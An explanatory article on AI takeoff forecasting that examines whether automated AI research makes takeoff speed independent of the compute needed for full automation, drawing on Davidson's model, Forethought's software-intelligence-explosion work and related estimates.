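# Whether AI-driven software progress decouples takeoff speed from the compute requirement for full automation

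## What the compute requirement, effective compute and takeoff speed mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing a modest share of human intellectual work to doing all of it, and then to abilities far beyond any person's. Takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Forecasts range from months to decades, and much of the disagreement is about how much computing it takes to train an AI system that can do all cognitive work. The less computing this takes, the earlier such a system arrives. In the best-known model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023 with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a lower requirement also tends to make the takeoff faster. The link between the requirement and takeoff speed is less obvious once AI systems do AI research themselves, because they could then improve the methods for building AI faster than people ever did, whatever year they start.

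### Training compute, software progress and effective compute

Companies train an AI system by running a program that works through a very large body of data and adjusts billions of the system's internal numbers to improve its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that process. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude.

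More training compute generally makes a system more capable, and so do better algorithms, data and training methods. Researchers usually measure this software progress by how much compute it saves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. Its simplest example is GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700, so efficiency by this measure rose 700-fold.

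Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose a company trains a system with 10^25 operations. It then expands to ten times as many chips, and its researchers find methods that need only a tenth of the compute for the same result. The next training run, over the same number of weeks, performs 10^26 operations and produces a system that would have required 10^27 with the old methods, so effective compute has grown 100-fold. Any figure for effective compute needs a reference date for the software, and most of the forecasts below use 2020 algorithms as the baseline.

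This multiplication is accurate only if a new method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. In a 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho points to methods whose savings vary with the size of the run. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, has a larger advantage over the older LSTM design when more compute goes into training. A figure such as "ten times the efficiency" for a scale-dependent algorithm like this is therefore correct only for a particular size of run.

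The pace of software progress is also uncertain. Ho's best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The GPT-2 figure is equivalent to a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, near the bottom of that interval. The two figures measure somewhat different things. Ho's guess covers all stages of training, including the later ones that teach a text predictor to reason through problems, while the GPT-2 figure covers text prediction at a fixed level that is now very modest.

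### The compute requirement

The compute requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive work. Davidson defines cognitive work as anything a person could do remotely, plus anything the brain does in on-site work. This includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not turning the wrench.

Effective compute accounts for both physical compute and the efficiency of algorithms, so software progress reduces the physical compute needed to meet the requirement but leaves the requirement itself unchanged. If the requirement is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a company whose algorithms are a thousand times as efficient as those of 2020 needs 10^33 physical FLOP.

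Davidson's median of 10^36 is very uncertain, because nobody has built such a system and the estimates rest on analogy. When he used it, the largest training run companies had carried out was about 3 × 10^24. He took the range of possible values, with small changes, from Bio Anchors, an earlier framework by Ajeya Cotra based on biological comparisons. Part of the spread comes from how long a system must work on each example before it learns anything from it. The range from ten seconds to a month per example covers about five orders of magnitude. Davidson also gave a 4% chance that training would need more computation than evolution did. Some readers thought these estimates too pessimistic, and he also ran his model with a median near 10^31, which is lower by a factor of 100,000.

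The compute requirement also depends on how much computation a system may use when it runs. A system that can think for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer, can match one that had more training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing among them helped as much as using a model 30 times larger. He guessed that using more computation at runtime could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more.

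Uncertainty about software compounds the uncertainty about the requirement. If the requirement is 10^36 operations and one of Ho's rates had held from 2020 to 2026, the physical compute needed in 2026 would be about 10^34 operations at 2x a year, 10^30 at 10x a year, and less than 10^26 at 50x a year. The calculation is only illustrative, since the rate surely did not hold steady, but it shows why two people can agree on the requirement and still disagree by decades about when anyone will meet it.

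Automating AI research may be easier than automating everything. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give several reasons. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. The companies that build AI know their own workflows better than anyone else's, have unmatched data on them, and would gain a large competitive edge from automating them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. A company can immediately check whether a change makes a program run faster, but it is harder to check whether a system gives good advice to a hospital, and the data for learning to give such advice may be scarce. AI could therefore surpass human researchers at improving algorithms while still trailing people at much other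 work.

The size of the difference is a matter of judgment. Davidson assumed a slight one, in which AI might have taken over, say, 40% of tasks in research and development by the time it can take over 20% of tasks in the economy. The difference could also be smaller than the optimists expect, since some research tasks are hard to automate too. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI agents might lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, a 2026 OpenAI model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete when given hours or days.

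### Two periods called takeoff

Writers use "takeoff" for two stretches of time, and a claim about one can be false of the other.

Takeoff before full automation is the period between AI that can do a modest share of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson starts this period at 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, though he concedes that the choice is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars could be enough to meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. A task counts once organisations could profitably hand it to AI within about a year of making that a priority, whether or not they have done so. AI's visible effects may therefore lag behind what it can do.

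Takeoff after full automation is the period from the full automation of AI research to AI far beyond human ability. This is close to the older sense of the word in the book *Superintelligence*, where takeoff is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

The software feedback loop operates in both periods but reaches full strength only after full automation. In this loop, better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI without new chips. Part of this is already happening. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. But tasks that still need people limit the gains from automating the rest. If AI automates half of research tasks, researchers can put all their time into the other half, and total output doubles. Adding more AI to the automated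 half raises output further, but by less and less, because the human half does not keep up. Under Davidson's best guess of how severe this bottleneck is, even unlimited AI on half the tasks would raise output at most eightfold. He had only weakly relevant evidence for that guess, so the limit could be well above or below eightfold.

Under full automation, human labour no longer limits the pace of research. If a software improvement halves the compute it takes to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, all of whom can work on the next improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this feedback loop a "software-driven intelligence explosion" when it sustains itself with no growth in compute or in human researchers. Full automation alone does not guarantee this, because new ideas get harder to find. Whether progress speeds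 up or dies away depends on how much progress a given increase in research effort produces, which the literature calls the returns to research effort, or r.

The two periods can overlap. If AI research is easier to automate than other work, the loop reaches full strength before full automation, and automated researchers are already working during the last part of takeoff. This matters for the compute requirement because software progress could provide whatever further improvement AI needs to reach full automation.

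### What a laboratory does with its compute

An AI company has to divide its chips between serving customers and doing research and development. The research and development uses that matter for takeoff are final training runs, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

A final training run produces the model that a company releases. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024 does not count "derisking runs", in which a company tests its plans before committing to them, as final training. On that definition, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training at 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese companies, they combined spending reported in stock-market filings with estimates of what the released models cost to train,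 and got 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

Most of the remainder goes to experiments, broadly defined to include trials of new ideas at various sizes, training data that the company generates with its own models, and models that it never releases. These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of actual operations. Spending has also grown since then. According to Epoch AI's guide to who uses AI chips, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

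Running AI researchers takes inference compute, the computing that a finished model uses when it works. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on how much inference compute companies devote to research and found none. The number of AI researchers a company could run is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million, but the true number could be ten times higher or lower. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's inference compute can generate in a day by the about 500,000 tokens that a model produces when it works on a research task for up to eight hours.

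This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than today's models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a much higher requirement. It starts with an estimate of the human brain's computation, adds a margin because brains are efficient, and arrives at 10^24 FLOP a year for the hardest tasks, give or take two orders of magnitude. That would occupy about 30 H800 chips, the type Denain and Wu use in their cost estimates, for each AI worker, even if the chips ran at peak speed. A company with a million of these chips could run about 30,000 workers, not millions, unless it found ways to run them with less compute.

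Thirty thousand tireless AI researchers would still be a large workforce, and they would need chips to test their ideas. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company that has automated research would use only 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, compared with 35% for their experiments and 20% for generating training data. If that is roughly right, testing the researchers' ideas would take several times as much compute as running the researchers.

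### The question

Takeoff speed is decoupled from the compute requirement if changing the requirement would change the length of takeoff little or not at all, both before full automation and after it. For example, suppose two worlds have the same chip factories, willingness to spend on AI and returns to research effort, but AI that can do all cognitive work requires 10^31 FLOP in 2020 algorithms in one world and 10^36 in the other. The high-requirement world will reach full automation later, with more chips and better software by then. Those differences count as part of the requirement's effect because they result from it.

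Davidson's model supports the view that takeoff speed depends heavily on the compute requirement for full automation, because a low requirement leaves a smaller gap to close and more room to close it quickly by buying chips. People who emphasise the software feedback loop reply that the requirement makes little difference, because automated researchers, once they exist, would improve software very quickly whether the requirement was low or high. Others hold that the length of takeoff depends on the supply of compute for experiments, so the requirement matters mainly because it affects how many chips the world has when AI takes over the research.

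## The view that a low compute requirement is what makes takeoff fast

This view comes from Davidson's 2023 model, in which the median takeoff before full automation lasts about three years. When he lowered the median compute requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

### Distance divided by speed

Davidson treats takeoff as a distance that AI developers have to cover, measured by the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and the effective compute needed for AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, from 10^32 FLOP for 20% of tasks to 10^36 FLOP for all of them, using 2020 algorithms. He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

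The evidence on how much more compute AI needs to do all tasks rather than 20% of them is weak and mixed. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains suggests one or two. A 10% larger brain is associated with roughly five extra IQ points, and he extends that relationship far beyond the data to estimate the effect of a tenfold increase. But this comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI can be far ahead of people at some tasks while far behind at others, so it might take over 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. On the other hand, companies often find it hard to hand over only part of a job, so AI good enough to take 20% of the work profitably may be nearly good enough to take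 all of it.

The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the world's largest training run. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy breaks this quantity into three factors:

effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. The length of takeoff is then roughly the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the number of orders of magnitude developers cover each year.

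Davidson assumes that investment accelerates at "wake-up", when AI could automate about 6% of tasks and its economic value becomes obvious. After that, world spending on chips doubles about every three years, and the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Spending on hardware research grows at 17% a year and spending on software research at 25%. He based these rates on loose comparisons, such as the growth of American research budgets after the Second World War and of research spending at chip companies like Nvidia.

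With these rates, the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once its share of the world's chips reaches its maximum. Over a gap of four orders of magnitude, growth averages about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years.

### What automation adds

The eight-year figure describes a world in which companies demonstrate their AI systems but never use them. The full model adds the effects of using them. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three core equations, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each equation turns capital, human labour and effective compute into output, and the level of automation determines how many tasks compute can do. The results feed into the next time step. A richer economy buys more chips, hardware research yields more operations per dollar, and software research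 gets more out of each operation. These gains enlarge the biggest training run, which lets AI take over more tasks, including more of the research. They also let companies run more copies of AI on the tasks it can already do.

The effect is small at first. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified version of Davidson's model in which research input is L^(1−f) × C^f, where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks that AI does. AI therefore adds f times the growth rate of C to the growth rate of research input. If C grows at 100% a year, this contribution matches the assumed 25% growth in human effort once AI does a quarter of the tasks. The simplified version leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot do, and Davidson thought the true crossover was perhaps nearer 35% of tasks.

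The full model includes those bottlenecks. Under its default settings, automating 20% of research tasks multiplies the rate of research by 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to about 60. The figure depends on how many AI systems work on the automated tasks.

Overall, automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. Davidson's toy calculation happens to produce the same number. Let x be the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do, which is 0.8 when takeoff begins. If x falls at a steady 1 per unit of time, takeoff lasts 0.8 units. If AI's help raises that rate to 1/x, so that progress speeds up as fewer tasks remain, takeoff lasts 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units.

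Davidson's estimate of takeoff rose from eight years to about twelve when he modeled human investment more carefully, then fell to five when he added AI automation. He next ran 10,000 simulations with settings drawn at random from the ranges he found plausible. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents these runs along with a public version of the model whose settings anyone can change. The median takeoff was 2.9 years in Davidson's summary and 3.6 in the published description of the model. It is shorter than five years partly because the typical gap in the simulations was smaller, at 3.3 orders of magnitude, and partly because in some of them AI research was much easier to automate than other work.

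Takeoff lasted 0.8 years or less in a tenth of the simulations and 12.5 years or more in another tenth. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye for things the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. His own median remained three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

### Why a low requirement shortens takeoff

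A low compute requirement for full automation limits the gap between the compute AI needs to do 20% of cognitive tasks and the compute it needs to do all of them. Davidson judged that a training run of 10^27 FLOP using 2020 algorithms would not be enough for 20%. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, the gap could be as large as nine orders of magnitude. If it takes 10^30, the gap can hardly be more than three, although Davidson would then put the requirement for 20% somewhat lower.

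A low requirement also lets companies scale up training faster, because the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins. A company can then make its run ten times as large in about two years by taking a bigger share, without waiting for new chip factories. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could still grow by three or four orders of magnitude, but that only one or two would remain by 2030. This room for growth matters most when the gap is small. In his simple calculation without AI automation, cutting the gap from four orders of magnitude to two reduces takeoff from eight years to two or three, because using a larger share of chips covers much of the smaller gap.

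Spending can also grow faster, since it starts from a lower base. Davidson assumed a correlation in the simulations, so that runs with a low requirement tended to have faster growth in investment. He added a similar correlation between the requirement and the gap. The ceiling on the gap follows almost entirely from logic, but these correlations are his judgments, and they produce some of the relationship between the requirement and takeoff speed in the results.

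A higher compute requirement can also speed up takeoff, because the chips that train an AI system can run copies of it afterwards. The more compute training requires, the more is available to run AI researchers when full automation arrives. Davidson works through a case with a requirement of 10^32 FLOP. The training run lasts four months, and the company then uses a tenth of those chips to run 100 million AI researchers, each of which needs 10^16 operations a second. He assumes that doubling software efficiency would by then take four million researcher-years, so the first doubling would take a month at most. If the requirement were 10^36 FLOP and each system needed the same compute to run, the company could run 10,000 times as many. With a requirement below about 10^28 FLOP, it might not have enough AI researchers to speed up research much.

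Davidson expected the step from full automation to superintelligence to take less than a year in most cases, whether the compute requirement was low or high. The claim that a low requirement makes takeoff fast therefore applies mainly to the period before full automation. In his framework, a high requirement favors faster progress after full automation, at least until the AI researchers run short of compute for experiments.

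### How much the answer depends on the settings

The table compares the length of takeoff, in years, at the higher and lower median requirements, first for tasks across the whole economy and then for tasks in hardware and software research only. It covers the simulations in which full automation arrives by 2100.

| | Median requirement 10^36 | Median requirement 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 |
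| Whole economy, median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Whole economy, 90th percentile | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Research only, 10th percentile | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Research only, median | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Research only, 90th percentile | 14.6 | 9.1 |

The lower requirement brings the median date of full automation forward from 2043 to 2034 and shortens the median takeoff across the economy by about 40%. Within AI research, it shortens the median takeoff by only 14% and has almost no effect on the fastest takeoffs. It mainly makes very slow takeoffs less likely there. So even in the model behind this view, the compute requirement is much more weakly linked to takeoff speed in AI research than in the economy as a whole.

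Davidson nevertheless ranked the compute requirement as the most important setting for takeoff speed, followed by the size of the gap. He ranked the settings by moving each one from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. A setting could therefore rank high because he was very unsure about it and so moved it a long way, and his uncertainty about the compute requirement spanned many orders of magnitude.

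Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote AI 2027, tried the model with a requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP. He also reduced the gap to a factor of 100, since a low requirement probably goes with a small gap, and doubled the returns to software research. With these settings, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028. Davidson's best-guess settings give full automation in 2044 after a five-year takeoff. A few reasonable changes can therefore move the forecast a long way, but Kokotajlo's result doesn't isolate the effect of the lower requirement, because the other two changes also speed up takeoff.

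A critic who read the model's code found that raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks can make early automation arrive sooner. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than the default but keeps the default estimate for 20% of tasks. The forecaster would raise the requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 and the gap from 10^4 to 10^7, which leaves the 20% point at 10^32. Early automation should then arrive when it did before, because nothing about the easier tasks has changed. In the model, however, wake-up, at 6% of tasks, comes about two and a half years earlier.

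The cause is a shortcut in the model. It calculates the compute needed for every level of automation from just the requirement and the gap, and it always makes the stretch below 20% automation half as wide as the stretch above. Widening the upper stretch by three orders of magnitude widens the lower one by one and a half, so the easiest tasks need about 10^28.5 FLOP instead of 10^30. Davidson chose this proportion partly for convenience. His best guess was that the lower stretch is at least as wide as the upper one, but in some scenarios that would have implied that the AI of the time could already do far more than 1% of the world's cognitive work, and AI revenues were clearly too low for that.

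The critic rewrote the code so that the easier tasks no longer depended on the requirement. With the requirement at 10^39 and the gap at 10^7, takeoff then lasted 11 years instead of the original 8.6. Fixing the shortcut therefore strengthens the link between a high requirement and a slow takeoff. The change in duration also shows that the forecasts in years depend on the shape of a curve that nobody has measured.

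The same critic objected more generally that changing the model's settings shows how the world behaves only if the model has captured what drives takeoff. Davidson reported that it was hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without a requirement of at least 10^38. But takeoff could be slow for reasons that have little to do with compute, even if the requirement were quite low. For example, companies might automate the easy tasks, find that they lack good training data for the harder ones, and lose their investors. Davidson's model has no variable for data, so its results are not evidence against this possibility.

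### The software feedback already in the model

In Davidson's model, takeoff speed depends on the software feedback loop as well as the compute requirement, and the strength of that loop depends partly on the setting for r. To estimate r, Davidson compared progress in image recognition with the growth of research in that field. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute needed to match an early image-recognition system halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency growth rate of about 52% a year. Research inputs, which he estimated from counts of published authors, grew by about 20% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.5.

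He then halved r from 2.5 to 1.25 because he expected slower progress on training a new kind of AI than in image recognition, where researchers can test ideas quickly against a standard benchmark. The adjustment is reasonable, but no measurement supports it. Leaving r at 2.5 would bring full automation forward by about three years and make takeoff faster. The simulations allowed values from 0.8 to 5.

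Even the halved value is above 1, the level at which software progress can accelerate without additional chips. Davidson put the chance of at least a temporary acceleration of this kind at about 65%. Several other assumptions restrain it. Returns fall towards zero as software approaches an assumed physical limit, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts, and a fixed share of research tasks are experiments that need physical compute. Someone who believes that software feedback or experiment compute determines the speed of takeoff could express much of that belief by changing these settings, so the disagreement with Davidson is largely about how strong each effect is.

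His scenarios also suggest that a low compute requirement does not produce a fast takeoff without AI automation. In his best-guess scenario for short timelines, takeoff across the economy lasts 3.7 years. Without any AI automation it lasts 16.5 years, longer than the 14 years in the equivalent scenario for medium timelines. These figures don't isolate the effect of automating software research, because automation here also includes hardware research and the wider economy. For research tasks alone, takeoff is still faster in the short-timeline scenario even without automation, at 8.8 years compared with 12.5.

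The loop is easier to see in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a revision of the model by another author who discussed it with Davidson. It uses newer data from Epoch AI, in which the effective compute of leading systems grows about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. It also lowers the requirement to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, by assuming that the AI of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks and working out how much more compute the rest would need. With both changes, full automation arrives around 2030 instead of 2040. In the central scenario, software efficiency rises by six or seven orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, while hardware efficiency rises by about four. The lower requirement helps bring the date forward, but most of the speed at the end comes from software. However, the 2.5% is a guess, and the new requirement depends on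 both that guess and the same unmeasured curve that the critic questioned.

Davidson has since studied the software loop separately, at the research organisation Forethought. His central estimate of its strength has hardly changed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) puts the median r at 1.2.

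## The view that automated software research makes takeoff fast at any requirement

The case for a fast takeoff at any compute requirement starts from the point where AI can do all of AI research and the software feedback loop reaches full strength. Davidson and Daniel Eth argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly, whatever the limits on hardware.

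Other technologies have fed back into their own development, as when faster chips run better software for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI research could be different because AI would do much more of the work of developing its successor. They estimate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They also argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, which suggests that more and faster researchers would speed it up. The comparison is weaker for added researchers because they might have to wait for chips, whereas losing nine-tenths of a laboratory's staff would leave chips idle.

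### A loop that can speed up or die away

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. The researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If each takes three times as many, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

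Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first doubling still takes two months, but each later one takes 75% as long as the one before, so the second takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up if each doubling of software needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce doubles each time. Eth and Davidson describe this with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 when progress slows and about 1.7 when it speeds up. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes two months.

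Software progress can be fast for a while even if the feedback loop is weakening. Suppose the first doubling of software under full automation takes a month. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think better software, better chips and higher spending together have recently achieved very roughly that much in a year. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

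### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues write the same loop as an equation that economists often use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how progress responds to more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software quality:

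growth rate = A^(−β) × E^λ

With a fixed number of researchers, every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β), so progress slows if β is positive. Only growth in E can prevent this.

Under full automation, E grows with A. Chan and colleagues give two reasons. If better software makes AI cheaper to run, the same chips can run proportionally more AI researchers. If it makes training more efficient, the company gets more capable researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this is worth proportionally more researchers too, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. Either way E = kA, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

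growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates when r = λ/β is above 1, because the exponent is then positive and each improvement speeds up the next. When r is below 1, each improvement slows the next.

The compute requirement does not appear in this condition. If two worlds have the same λ and β, but the first fully automated researchers need a training run of 10^31 FLOP in one and 10^36 FLOP in the other, software progress accelerates in both worlds or in neither. The requirement can change k, because it affects how many chips are available to run AI researchers, but k affects only the speed of progress, not whether it accelerates. The requirement could still matter indirectly if λ and β change as software improves. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches its physical limits, so they think an explosion is more likely if full automation arrives early.

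The equation leaves out compute for experiments and training data, and it reduces software quality to a single number. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how to weigh cheaper AI against more capable AI in that number. They also note that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates considered here.

### How feedback changes the effect of distance

For a numerical example, Chan and colleagues average published estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent pace at which software improvements have doubled training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings.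 They round this up to nine and add up the doubling times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that speed, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today.

The same equation can show how much longer takeoff lasts when software must improve more. The table extends the example to show how many months software needs to become 100 times and 10,000 times as efficient if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Its figures are illustrative and do not come from Chan and colleagues.

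| | 100-fold gain | 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last (r about 1.39) | 16 | 18 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months (r = 1) | 30 | 60 |
| Each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last (r about 0.8) | 53 | 231 |

Suppose that AI automates AI research before it can do other work, and that effective compute must still rise 100-fold to meet the requirement for automating all cognitive work. If that requirement were 100 times higher, effective compute would have to rise 10,000-fold. With a constant doubling time, software progress alone would take 30 months longer to meet the higher requirement. With r at 1.39, it would take less than three months longer, because the last doublings take only days. If r were below 1 and each doubling took 1.2 times as long as the last, it would take almost 15 years longer. Compared with a constant doubling time, a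 higher requirement therefore adds less delay when r is above 1 and more when r is below 1.

How much accelerating progress shrinks the effect of a higher requirement depends on λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 is high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Models of this kind usually cap λ at 1 to allow for duplicated work, and Forethought uses 0.6 in a later simulation. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last. Progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast, and software would have to improve nearly a millionfold first, compared with about 370-fold in the original example. The 100-fold gain would take 22 months and the 10,000-fold gain 32. The higher requirement would therefore add ten months, a noticeable delay but a shorter one than at a constant pace.

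The 10,000-fold column also assumes that r stays constant over much more progress. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, and nobody knows how far software can improve before that happens.

### How much progress could fit into one year

The later Forethought paper, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates the loop with limits on how far software can improve. The simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, while compute stays the same from then on. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing values at random for three main quantities.

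The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes when these systems start work, compared with 2020–2024. It ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. This is far below 900 because researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and share the same compute. The estimate relies partly on surveys of AI researchers' expectations, one of which had only five respondents.

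The returns to research effort, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6. This gives progress about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and in their simulation r falls steadily to zero as software approaches those limits. They assume that a company trains the first fully automated researchers with 10^28 FLOP, about 10,000 times their estimate of what a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. They expect AI to close most or all of that gap and then gain a further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude through better data and learning methods than people have. The compute needed to automate research affects the simulation only through their estimate of how far software can improve, which they consider especially uncertain.

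A fourth quantity, p, determines how quickly the pace changes. It measures how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel research labour doubles, and it ranges from 0.15 to 0.6 with a median of 0.3. The simulation updates the doubling time after each doubling:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

With p at 0.3, progress accelerates much more slowly than in Chan and colleagues' example. Even if r is 2.5, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, compared with two or three times in their example.

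The results are measured in years of total AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. The table gives the chance of each result in the main simulation and in two variants.

| | 3 years within 1 year | 3 years within 4 months | 10 years within 1 year | 10 years within 4 months |
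|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With time for retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With a gradual start | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The retraining variant accounts for the months it takes to train a new model. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training time has to halve, and developers give up some capability gains to shorten it. In the gradual variant, AI increasingly speeds up research over the five years before full automation. This variant gives higher chances of ten years' progress, probably because its assumptions are more generous, since r starts at a median of 1.7 and software has more room to improve.

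Three years of progress is roughly the improvement from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require a new approach to building AI or about 30 orders of magnitude of software improvement. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. The model assumes that the company never pauses to check that its systems are safe or to let people understand what the systems have discovered.

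In a typical run, most of the speed comes from the initial jump to eight times the recent pace of software progress. When r starts at its median of 1.2, it falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, or roughly two orders of magnitude, and progress then slows. Acceleration is therefore brief, and a longer distance takes almost proportionally longer to cover. But the added time is short. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and half of that growth, in orders of magnitude, came from software. At eight times that speed, software alone would gain four orders of magnitude a year, so a requirement 100 times higher would add about six months. In the simulation, a higher requirement therefore adds fewer months than it would at the recent pace, even where feedback is too weak to make distance unimportant.

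### When people still do some of the research

The condition that r must be above 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops this assumption. In its model, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks as software improves but never quite all of them, so the tasks left to people always limit research output. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, which means extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. The limit is then about six times what people could produce alone when AI does half the tasks, and about 370 times when it does 90%.

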